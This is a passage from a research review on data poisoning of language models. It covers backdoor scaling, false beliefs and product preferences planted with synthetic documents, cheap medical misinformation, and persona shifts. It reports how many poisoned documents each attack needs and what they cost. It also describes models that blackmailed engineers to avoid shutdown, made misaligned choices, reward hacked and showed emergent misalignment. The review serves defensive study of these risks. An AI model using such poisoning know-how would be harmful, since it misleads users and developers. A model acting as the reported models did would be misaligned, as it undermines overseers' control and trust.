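The same documents can cause both a backdoor and a general loss of quality, and the two effects can scale differently. Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included a trigger followed by either random characters or French. These are ordinary backdoor documents, but they measured only how well the models predicted clean text. They spend most of the paper trying to explain why the damage followed a fractional power of the poison rate $\varepsilon$.

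In the simplest theory, the damage should be proportional to the square of the poison rate $\varepsilon$. Training on clean data brings the model to a minimum of its prediction error, where the error curve is flat. A little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the error rises with the square of that distance. Halving the poison rate would then cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the error depends smoothly enough on the poison rate, so a fractional power means some assumption of the simple theory fails.

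They then construct a case they can solve exactly, a linear regression with $P$ parameters and $D$ examples, which is much simpler than a language model. Each example carries information about just one parameter. Clean examples vary in strength, and the chance of a strength above $t$ falls as $t^{-q}$, so a few rare examples carry a lot of information. Poisoned examples have false labels. The learner caps the influence of any single example at $\tau$. A higher cap keeps more of the information from the rare, strong examples but also lets the poison do more harm, so the best cap depends on the poison rate.

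If the number of examples per parameter stays fixed, the damage $\Delta$ is

$$\Delta \approx K\tau^{-q} + C\varepsilon\tau^2$$

where the first term is the clean information lost to the cap and the second is the harm from poison. With the best choice of $\tau$, the damage grows as $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$. If there are very many clean examples for every parameter, the two effects combine differently:

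$$\Delta \approx (A\tau^{-(q-1)} + B\varepsilon\tau)^2$$

The damage then grows as $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$. For $q = 2$, the exponents in the two cases are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison rate a hundredfold lowers the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Simulations of the regression matched both predictions.

The reason for the difference is similar to the competing-text argument. When a parameter has only a few clean examples, one poisoned example can dominate it. The poison rate then determines how many parameters are affected but has little effect on how badly. When every parameter has many clean examples, each also receives some poisoned ones, but the clean examples dilute them.

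In both cases, $\Delta$ is an average over all the parameters, just as perplexity on clean text is an average over all kinds of text. That is why it follows the rate. An attacker with a trigger cares about only one association. Halder and colleagues don't analyse such an attack, but their formula for a single parameter can be applied to one. If $k$ poisoned examples and clean examples with a total strength of $W$ all concern the same parameter, and the cap doesn't affect the clean ones, the error in that parameter is proportional to

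$$\frac{k}{k+W}$$

This is the competing-text formula with the strength of the clean examples in place of their number. If no clean example affects the parameter, $W$ is zero and the poison alone determines its value, even when $\varepsilon$ is too small for the average damage to be detectable. The 250-document models behaved much like this, producing gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

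The agreement is suggestive, but a linear regression weighs its examples by design, so it can't show that a language model does the same. Halder and colleagues have to assume that limited training time acts like the cap on influence to connect their theory to real pretraining. They support one part of this assumption with measurements on one 168-million-parameter model. They also warn that the power law may not hold at very small poison rates.

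### Predictions for beliefs and personas

If this account is right, planting a false claim about an obscure subject should take about as many documents as planting a simple backdoor, and that number should stay nearly constant as the corpus grows, until the corpus contains a comparable amount of competing text. A false claim about a famous subject should take far more documents, and the number should grow with the corpus. Larger models shouldn't be much easier to mislead about famous subjects, because they learn more from each competing document as well as from each false one. If a few hundred documents changed a large model's answers about the Nile, the assumption that models weigh text by volume would be wrong.

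Competing text should also affect how long a false belief lasts. After the last poisoned document, the model continues to train on ordinary text containing the usual answer about a famous subject, so a false belief about that subject should fade faster than one about an obscure subject. Experimenters could test this by training a model on the same number of poisoned documents about each subject and then continuing on clean text.

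For personas, the prediction depends on what the poisoned documents have to do. If they have to outweigh all the training data about how people and assistants behave, then $m$ is enormous and a few hundred documents should do almost nothing. If they only have to select a character the model has already learned, the model would be learning a short rule, as with a backdoor, and the effect could depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus.

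A result from Wei and colleagues suggests that models have difficulty learning a character from examples of its speech. They inserted chats in which each username belonged to someone with a particular set of traits. The models memorised the chats, but did little better than chance when asked to pick a user's traits from ten options. In the reverse task of matching a username to a set of traits, they scored at most 34%, on chats that appeared 64 times. These were other people's characters and the models were small by current standards, so we can infer little from the result about whether a model would adopt a character as its own.

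A useful test would use poisoned documents to attach the same persona to a rare name in one version and to AI assistants in general in the other. The competing-text account predicts that the rare name would need few documents in a corpus of any size, while the general version would need more as the amount of other text about assistants grew. If both versions needed about the same small number, the better explanation would be that the documents select a character the model already has.

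## 2025 and 2026: false beliefs and preferences

The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment had almost no competing text, but someone who wants a model to recommend a particular car or give wrong advice about vaccines usually has to overcome a lot of it. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how much false or slanted text that takes. Most of them added the text after pretraining, so their numbers don't apply directly to documents on the web. In this literature, "belief" means only that a model behaves as if a claim were true.

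### A preference for one of two companies

Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, on about 40 tokens per parameter, or twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount. They tried to make each model favour one company over a rival, using one of three pairs from the list that Zhang and colleagues had used: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, or Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that praised the chosen company for qualities such as reliability or price. They repeated 40 of these many times in the training data and kept the other 20 for testing. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

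The test followed that of Zhang and colleagues, but the two answers differed only in their swapped company names. The unpoisoned base models favoured the chosen company 52% to 55% of the time.

Graf and colleagues report their results by poison rate. The table below orders the results by the number of poisoned tokens, calculated from each rate and a corpus of 40 tokens per model parameter. The last two columns show how many percentage points the score rose above that of an unpoisoned model of the same size.

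| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Poison rate | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
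| 1.0 million | 260 million | 0.01% | +15.1 | +2.9 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 10.4 million | 260 million | 0.1% | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 28.4 million | 709 million | 0.1% | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

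In the base models, the shift grows with the number of poisoned tokens from almost every row of the table to the next, although neighbouring rows often differ tenfold in poison rate. For example, 260,000 poisoned tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points at a rate of 0.01%, and 284,000 moved a model eleven times larger by 11.1 points at 0.001%. The results at 2.6 and 2.8 million tokens are also close (18.6 and 17.6 points), but they are weaker evidence because the shift levels off near 20 points, where very different token counts produce similar shifts.

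The clearest exception is in the middle of the table, where 520,000 tokens at 0.001% gave 11.2 points and 600,000 tokens at 0.01% gave 16.0. The share may matter a little, or the difference may be chance, since each score averages only 20 test questions for each of three pairs.

The larger models may also have offset some of the dilution. Unlike Souly and colleagues, Graf and colleagues did not vary corpus size at a fixed model size.

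The result still doesn't fit the competing-text argument well. The web has a lot of text about Boeing and Airbus, and a corpus eleven times larger should contain about eleven times as much of it, so the same amount of poison should have had less effect. One explanation is that most of this text doesn't compete with the poison. The unpoisoned models scored close to 50%, which suggests that ordinary text doesn't consistently favour either company and that the poison therefore had no established preference to overcome.

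A preference was still harder to implant than a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, which contained 420,000 tokens, implanted a backdoor at every model size. In the preference tests, the closest amounts, 284,000 and 520,000 tokens, raised the score only from about 52% to about 63%.

The poison was also repetitive. If each text had about 50 tokens, 26,000 tokens would contain about 13 copies of each of the 40 texts, and 52 million would contain about 26,000. The model presumably learned very little from the later copies, which may be why the shift levelled off.

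### How much of the preference survived fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same clean set of chat and safety examples. The shifts shrank, and the number of poisoned tokens no longer predicted their size. The smallest model kept a shift of 7.4 points after about 2.6 million poisoned tokens, while the 709-million-parameter model kept 2.7 points after 2.8 million. The same two models also differed at the lower amount, with 5.5 points left after 260,000 tokens and 1.5 after 284,000.

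Adding more poison didn't increase the final shift in the larger models. In the 709-million-parameter model, the final shift stayed at about one point when the poison increased a hundredfold, from 284,000 to 28.4 million tokens. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept 40% of its original shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. Larger models may learn more from the clean examples, as they seem to from the poison, but the experiment doesn't test this.

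These results are for poison formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Plain text without labels shifted the base models about as much, by 17 to 20 points at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. After fine-tuning, 9 points of this shift remained in the smallest model and none in the largest. The largest model had trained on 52 million poisoned tokens, more than 120 times the number in the 250 documents.

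Some of the loss may come from a change in test format. Graf and colleagues questioned each base model in the format of the poisoned documents it was trained on, but each fine-tuned model in a chat format, so a model could have kept the preference without showing it in chat. The decline with model size may not be general, since Zhang and colleagues saw no clear trend by size.

### Medical misinformation

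Alber and colleagues (2025), at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, tested false claims that could do more harm. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, they replaced part of the Pile with false medical articles and trained new models on the result. In their vaccine experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

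According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. The effect is modest compared with that of Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor at the same poison rate. But even a small increase could matter a great deal in medicine, and a hospital that relied on benchmark scores would not detect it.

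The vaccine result comes from a single corpus size, so it is consistent with needing either a fixed number of articles or a fixed share of the corpus. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a fixed number would still mean 2,000 articles, while a fixed share would mean 300,000. Writing them would cost 5 dollars in the first case and about 750 dollars in the second, which would hardly stop anyone.

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* lists how often each medical concept occurs in the training corpus, which most poisoning studies don't report. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent, and the names of specific medications are among the rarest. Most of these mentions come from medical papers and abstracts. If competing text makes a belief harder to change, implanting a false claim about a rare drug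 should take fewer articles than implanting one about blood pressure. Counts like these would make it possible to test that.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. It doesn't require finding the poisoned documents. According to the review, the defence caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. About 19% of the answers it flagged were harmless.

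### Facts that a model already knows

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on new text, as developers do to update a model. They chose 52 facts that have one well-established answer, such as the capital of France or the fastest animal, and paired each with a plausible false alternative, such as Marseille or the tiger. They generated texts for both versions in the style of news reports, encyclopedia entries, forum posts, academic papers and social media.

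Their *poison ratio*, which differs from a poison rate, is the fraction of texts in the new corpus that gave the false version of a tested fact. The corpus contained only texts about those facts, so at a ratio of 0.1 a model read nine true texts for every false one.

| Poison ratio | True texts for each false one | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 5% to 9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 27% to 33% |
| 0.9 | about 0.1 | over 55% |
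| 1.0 | 0 | over 55%, up to about 64% |

Another 25% to 35% of answers were typically unclear or matched neither version, and this share changed little with the ratio. The false answers mostly replaced correct ones, so the models didn't just become less certain.

The paper's abstract reports over 55% for ratios of 0.5 and above, but the detailed results support that figure only from 0.9. An earlier workshop abstract for *Layer of Truth* stated that "flips occur with minimal poisoned exposure", which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 5% to 9% false answers after a model was trained on thousands of false texts.

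These results seem to depend on the share of text about a fact that is false, which is the $k/(k+m)$ of the competing-text model. The amount of false text alone can't explain them. A full run had 12,000 training steps, so at a ratio of 0.1 the model was trained on the equivalent of about 1,200 steps of false text, yet fewer than 10% of the final answers were the false ones. At a ratio of 1.0, the answers shifted visibly towards the false ones after about 1,000 steps. The amount of false text was similar in both cases, but in the first the model was also trained on nine times as much true text as false text about the same facts. This compares the end of one run with the early part of another, so differences in the learning rate may also have played a part.

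The original pretraining data must have contained far more statements that Paris is the capital of France than the new corpus contained false ones, yet it gave little protection when the new corpus contained only the false version. The share that matters here therefore can't be the share of false statements in everything the model has read. A developer who updates a model with recent web pages may need to worry about the balance of claims in the update, even if the original corpus was enormous.

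Common, concrete facts also shifted more than specialised ones, the opposite of what the competing-text argument implies for the web. But Churina and colleagues controlled the ratio of true to false texts, so common facts didn't have the extra support they would have in an ordinary corpus. The experiment suggests that without that support, being well known doesn't protect a fact.

The switch to a false answer tended to come abruptly after a long stretch with little change. It carried over imperfectly when the researchers asked the same questions in Russian. Correct answers became less common, but more of the answers that replaced them were unclear than in English.

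Some of the false answers may result from general damage to the models. Their scores on a commonsense benchmark fell sharply in every poisoned condition, while the same kind of training without poison lowered scores much less. Late in training, models that had to justify their false answers often produced fragments or repeated themselves.

### Thousands of documents about one false fact

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to hold a particular false belief, for example to study how it behaves in a situation that doesn't exist yet. A common method is *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that all treat a claim as true, then fine-tune another model on them.

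Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, mostly used Llama 3.3 70B and implanted one false fact at a time. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact was true. A language model turned this into news articles, textbook passages and other documents of about 500 tokens each. The standard run used 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker in front of each synthetic document, the trained model mentioned the false fact too often in unrelated conversations.

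The researchers also tried 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The false belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. That is 8 to 40 times as many documents as Souly and colleagues' 250, and about 2 to 12 times as many tokens.

When Slocum and colleagues used far fewer distinct documents but repeated each one more often, keeping the total amount of training the same, belief in the more plausible facts did not weaken. For one implausible fact, using 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000 lowered the belief rate from 80% to 50%. Generating a full set of 40,000 documents cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

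How plausible a claim was made a large difference. The 24 false facts fell into four groups:

- Events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries
- False versions of earlier events, such as a golfer turning down a move that he in fact made
- Technical errors that look plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
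- Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

The method usually worked for the first three groups and was unreliable for the fourth. The probability that the model assigned to the false answer before fine-tuning accounted for about 60% of the variation in results between facts on most tests. The difference between groups fits the competing-text argument, since no text contradicts the first group and an enormous amount contradicts the fourth. It doesn't prove the argument, because a false claim about gravity conflicts with many other things the model has learned, not only with direct statements of the law.

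### Testing whether the belief holds

A model can repeat a claim without using it elsewhere, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models applied false facts in other tasks. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models generally used the false facts in such tasks, unless the facts were among the most implausible.

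The researchers then challenged the models in three ways. They told a model that its fine-tuning had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They gave it a text based on the false fact and asked what was wrong with the text. They also had a second model argue against the belief over four turns. Most beliefs outside the implausible group survived all three challenges, and the models often tried to persuade the second model. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made hardly any difference in a model trained for reasoning. Models given the false claim only in their instructions often abandoned it.

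An implausible belief could show up in one setting but not in another. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when critiquing a text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cites these mixed results as a reason to check whether training has instilled a belief before relying on it in an experiment.

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, identified most of the falsehoods. It missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers caution that a detectable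 difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe might pick up peculiarities of the synthetic documents.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned 25 models on 10,000 documents each, with one false fact per model. They didn't look for the minimum number of documents, so their result is consistent with Slocum and colleagues' range but doesn't narrow it. Their main models had 8 billion parameters. In one test, a user asked about the false fact and then twice insisted that reliable sources contradicted the answer. The fine-tuned models kept to their beliefs better than a model that had received the fact in its prompt, but they were again weaker on claims that contradict basic knowledge. Fine-tuning on a single fact also made the models worse at telling real people, places and companies from invented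 ones.

The paper mainly studies a different method, in which Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about many false facts. Each fact was stated in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would later accept any new fact placed there. After training on 10,000 facts, the model accepted 86% of new ones on simple questions, up from 9%. Adding more documents per fact helped much less. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, the model accepted 21% of new facts with one document per training fact and 32% with 500. The model was learning a general habit of trusting that part of the prompt, so the 21% figure isn't evidence that one document can implant a belief.

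### Consistency and credibility

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents made them effective. They started with a poor set that contained contradictions, vague references to the false fact and obvious placeholders, and had another model revise it with different aims. Making the documents agree with the description of the false world and stating the claim more directly both helped a lot, while making the documents look more realistic helped much less.

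They tested credibility separately by editing the finished documents to mention famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Belief in the false fact was about the same in all three versions. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but the change also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

Consistency probably matters because documents that agree with one another change the model in the same direction, no matter whom they quote. This fits Krestnikov's experiments, in which consistent errors competed with the truth better than random errors did.

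Credibility might matter more where sources disagree. All the synthetic documents supported the same claim, so training did not require the model to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models can learn to give more weight to documents that look reliable.

With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, using more kinds of document barely changed the answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved results on tasks where the false fact was only indirectly relevant. Someone who only wants a model to name a certain product therefore needs fewer kinds of document than someone who wants the model to reason from a false premise.

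### From fine-tuning to the web

In the synthetic-document experiments, half of the fine-tuning text supported the false claim and the other half was unrelated to it. In a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, five million tokens would be about 0.00003% of the text, alongside everything else people have written on the subject. The fine-tuning also came last, so no later training could weaken the belief. Both differences suggest that an attacker would need more documents in pretraining.

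There are also reasons why pretraining might take fewer documents. Slocum and colleagues had to change a model that had already learned the true answer, and they trained only a small set of added parameters, leaving the original ones fixed. Poison in a pretraining corpus reaches the model while it is still learning about the subject. None of these studies tested the same documents in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the estimate of 2,000 to 10,000 is for fine-tuning and can't be used to predict how many it would take on the web.

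*Rewriting History* (2025) added and removed documents related to particular facts during pretraining. Extra documents consistently made a model more likely to learn a fact, but didn't guarantee that it would.

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studies real seeded documents, in this case Wikipedia edits. A volunteer group, Pro-Animal Wikipedians, made 125 edits that added sourced information about animal welfare to 115 articles. The three authors, one of whom belongs to the group, argue that such a campaign measurably shapes how language models treat the subject.

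Their evidence doesn't show this for a model trained on the whole web. They fine-tuned one small Llama model on 118 sections from the edits and another on 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. The first had a perplexity of 8.4 on the animal-welfare text, compared with 12.4 for the second and 11.9 for the original model. In the abstract, they describe this text as held out from training, but in the methods section they say they tested each model on the same two sets used for fine-tuning. A model usually predicts text better after training on it, so the improvement is unsurprising.

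Brazilek and colleagues also estimated which training documents most influenced the model's predictions. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential were always edits by the group. But the alternatives were random Wikipedia passages, so almost any text about animal welfare might have ranked as high. The researchers acknowledge that they measured how well a model predicts text, not what a chatbot tells its users. It is still unknown whether 125 edits have any visible effect among trillions of tokens.

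The table compares the studies by what they tried to change. "Points" are percentage points above an unpoisoned model.

| Study | Behaviour | Amount of poison | Other training data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues, base models | Preferring one of two companies | 26,000 to 52 million tokens per preference | Pretraining corpus of 2.6 to 52 billion tokens | 3 to 21 points |
| Graf and colleagues, after fine-tuning | The same | The same | The same, then clean fine-tuning | 1 to 7 points |
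| Zhang and colleagues | Product preferences and false facts | At least 1 million tokens per comparison | Pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens, then post-training | Consistent increase, probably 25 points at most |
| Alber and colleagues | Vaccine misinformation | 2,000 articles, or 1 million tokens | Pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens | 4.8% more harmful answers |
| Churina and colleagues | False versions of well-known facts | 10%, 50%, or 90% and above of texts on those facts | True texts on the same facts | False answers to 5–9%, 27–33%, or over 55% of questions |
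| Slocum and colleagues | One false fact per model | 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens | Ordinary web pages, in fine-tuning | Belief usually appears, but is fragile if implausible |
| Sutradhar and Roger | One false fact per model | 10,000 documents | None reported, in fine-tuning | Belief resists rebuttal better than a fact in the prompt |
| Brazilek and colleagues | Treatment of animal welfare | 118 Wikipedia sections | None, in fine-tuning | Better prediction of those sections, with no test of answers |

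## 2025 and 2026: changes of persona

A persona shift is harder to score than the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues implanted, because no single question can measure it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes, such as traits, values and style. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, as long as their values stay the same.

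A change of persona is also hard to measure because every model already shows a little of almost every trait. The result is always a difference between two rates, and the size of that difference depends on which questions the tester chose.

Much of the pretraining evidence comes from a test of 4,174 short scenarios in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). In each scenario, an AI system can either do what its developers would want or make a *misaligned* choice, one that serves its own ends, such as avoiding shutdown. Small models often favour whichever option comes first, so Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders and in four wordings. A model that guessed would make the misaligned choice half the time.

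### Text about well and badly behaved AI systems

Some researchers suspect that models trained on the web's many stories about machines turning on people learn to expect an AI to misbehave, and then misbehave themselves. They call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic thinks the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil, according to the news report *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*. The company offered this explanation after the fact, and it does not come from a controlled comparison.

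In a controlled comparison, Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of *midtraining*, a late stage of pretraining with better data. They used other language models to generate roughly 15 million documents, including news articles, lectures, research papers and film plots. Half were about AI systems that behave well and half about ones that behave badly. Some models trained on one half throughout, at about 1% of all tokens. Others trained on only 500 million tokens from one half, either spread through midtraining or concentrated in an extra billion tokens at the end. Every model then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

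The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions that the documents were based on. The post-training figures come from tests using a prompt that tells the model it is an AI assistant, the closest match to the base-model test.

| Documents added | When | Tokens added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| None, and text about AI removed | | 0 | 30.9% | 31.4% |
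| Badly behaved AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Badly behaved AI | Midtraining | 500 million | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Badly behaved AI | Last billion tokens | 500 million | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Well behaved AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Well behaved AI | Midtraining | 500 million | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Well behaved AI | Last billion tokens | 500 million | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Text about AI clearly changed these models, but the amount of text doesn't predict the size of the change. The models trained on bad examples throughout had the same 500 million midtraining tokens as the second group, plus 5 billion earlier ones, yet their base version changed less. Its result of 50.8% is about what guessing would give.

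After post-training, that model made fewer misaligned choices than the model with no added documents, even though more than seven million documents about villainous AI had been added to its corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They trained only one model per condition because each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time. Chance could therefore explain some of these odd results, but it's less likely to explain the drop from 45% to 9%.

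Five and a half billion tokens is about 13,000 times as much text as the 250 backdoor documents contained, and 500 million is about 1,200 times as much. But Tice and colleagues weren't trying to find the minimum amount needed. Misalignment rates usually reached their final level fairly early in midtraining, so less text might have been enough.

Each question in the table had about 2,800 documents on similar scenarios, roughly the number it took to implant a single false fact by fine-tuning. The documents showing good behavior also reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on 1,503 textbook questions for which nobody had written documents. The documents showing bad behavior affected answers to those questions when they came late in training, but not when they were spread throughout it.

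On a standard personality questionnaire, the good examples lowered the base models' scores for psychopathy and Machiavellianism but barely affected openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. So a billion-token intervention mostly changed how an AI acts in the kind of dilemma the documents described, rather than its character as a whole.

The type of document also mattered. Tice and colleagues also tried 5,219 long stories with a kind and steadfast AI added to them, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*. The stories contained 881 million tokens, more than the 500 million above, but had much less effect. Most of the tokens in a novel are about something other than the AI.

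### Reflections in the assistant's own voice

Minder and colleagues tried to give the model a persona directly instead of describing one. They had a language model use a written set of values to write first-person comments on ordinary web pages, and inserted one into each of about 10% of documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens. In the larger experiment, with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the comments totaled 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the text. Some models trained on the comments from the start and others only at the end, but the total amount was the same.

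Early insertion lowered the rate of risky choices on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments by about 19 percentage points compared with late insertion, which did no better than no insertion. This seems to contradict the finding of Tice and colleagues that late documents give most of the benefit, but the two groups used different text and different tests. In Minder and colleagues' models too, late insertion worked as well as early insertion or better against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

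An outsider couldn't easily copy this method. The gains on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers matched the comments in style and values. Every comment also began with a special marker that post-training reused for the assistant, though matching the marker mattered little. In smaller models, comments in the third person were hardly better than none at getting the model to follow the written values, and web pages about how an AI behaves are closer to these third-person comments.

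### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI tested Tice and colleagues' publicly available documents on a model the size of its o4-mini. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about good behaviour (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training but no safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

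On the multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues found. In conversation, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and the models trained on either kind were at least as well aligned as the model trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, all three had about the same average results. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to the model, which then helps it learn good behaviour. It also says that 340 million tokens may be too few.

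This is the best evidence against the idea that a few pretraining documents can shift a model's persona, since both the model and the tests were more realistic. It is still unknown whether the shift would have lasted if the documents had been inserted earlier or had been of a different kind.

### Broad changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning studies report far smaller numbers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it, and the models also began to give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) lists 6,000 examples in the insecure code dataset and 5,000 in a bad medical advice dataset used to produce the same effect.

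Larger models seem more susceptible. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares 13 models trained on the insecure code and finds almost no effect in the smallest, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion. Models above 200 billion parameters account for most of the trend, and one 20-billion-parameter model became slightly better behaved. If pretraining has a similar threshold, experiments on models with 3 or 7 billion parameters could miss the effect completely.

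In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described a "weird generalization". After they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book, the model took on a broad 19th-century persona. Open models showed a much weaker effect.

*Homeopathic Learning* followed this up with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b. The researchers put the name Michael in front of each request whose answer was an obsolete bird name. After training on only 600 of these examples, the models showed the old-fashioned persona in at most 10% of answers to general questions from "Michael". Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other people's names raised this to 72% in Qwen and 77% in Gemma. Other users rarely saw the persona.

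In one control, modern names alone produced almost no effect. In another, using 100 obsolete names instead of 600 in Gemma, with the same total number of examples and training steps, gave only 7.7%. So somewhere between 100 and 600 examples were enough to give this small model another persona, but only when a particular name appeared, which makes this a backdoor that triggers a persona.

The same study also tested *reward hacking*, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on 970 examples, and the poisoned ones included an instruction to care only about passing a grading script. When all 970 examples showed reward hacking, the model was about as misaligned as before training. When only 194 (20%) did and the rest were ordinary answers under an ordinary instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time under the grading-script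 instruction. Its behavior under the ordinary instruction did not change.

Text that merely describes reward hacking can also change a model's behavior. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier research in which documents claiming that language models often reward hack increased a model's reward hacking, and documents claiming the opposite reduced it.

Ordinary tests can easily miss a persona shift. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed the insecure code with examples of a helpful and harmless assistant. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) resembled a coding task, the rate was 25%. Reducing the insecure code to 20% of the mixture lowered that rate only to 22.3%.

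The broad change may also depend on how well the model learned the narrow behaviour. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often fine-tuned models showed a persona inside the training subject ($p_{\text{in}}$) and outside it ($p_{\text{out}}$). The two rates roughly followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

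where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The line was surprisingly similar across model families and sizes. With made-up values of $a = -1.5$ and $b = 1$, a model that shows the persona 20% of the time within the subject shows it 1% of the time elsewhere. At 50% within the subject, the rate elsewhere is 7%, and at 90% it is 41%. If something like this holds for poisoning, a weak dose would produce very little change of character, because the model first has to learn the narrow behaviour well.

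### Why these counts don't carry over to the web

The 6,000 code examples and the millions of documents in the pretraining experiments measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that developers are a thousand times more exposed than Tice and colleagues' results suggest.

As with implanted beliefs, dilution and timing are part of the difference. Six thousand documents in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be billions of tokens apart, and all of post-training would come after them. In the basic fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned examples are the whole training set and come last. The mixing experiments dilute the poison by a factor of only 5 or 35, rather than millions, and their clean data, unlike random web pages, was chosen to contrast with the poison.

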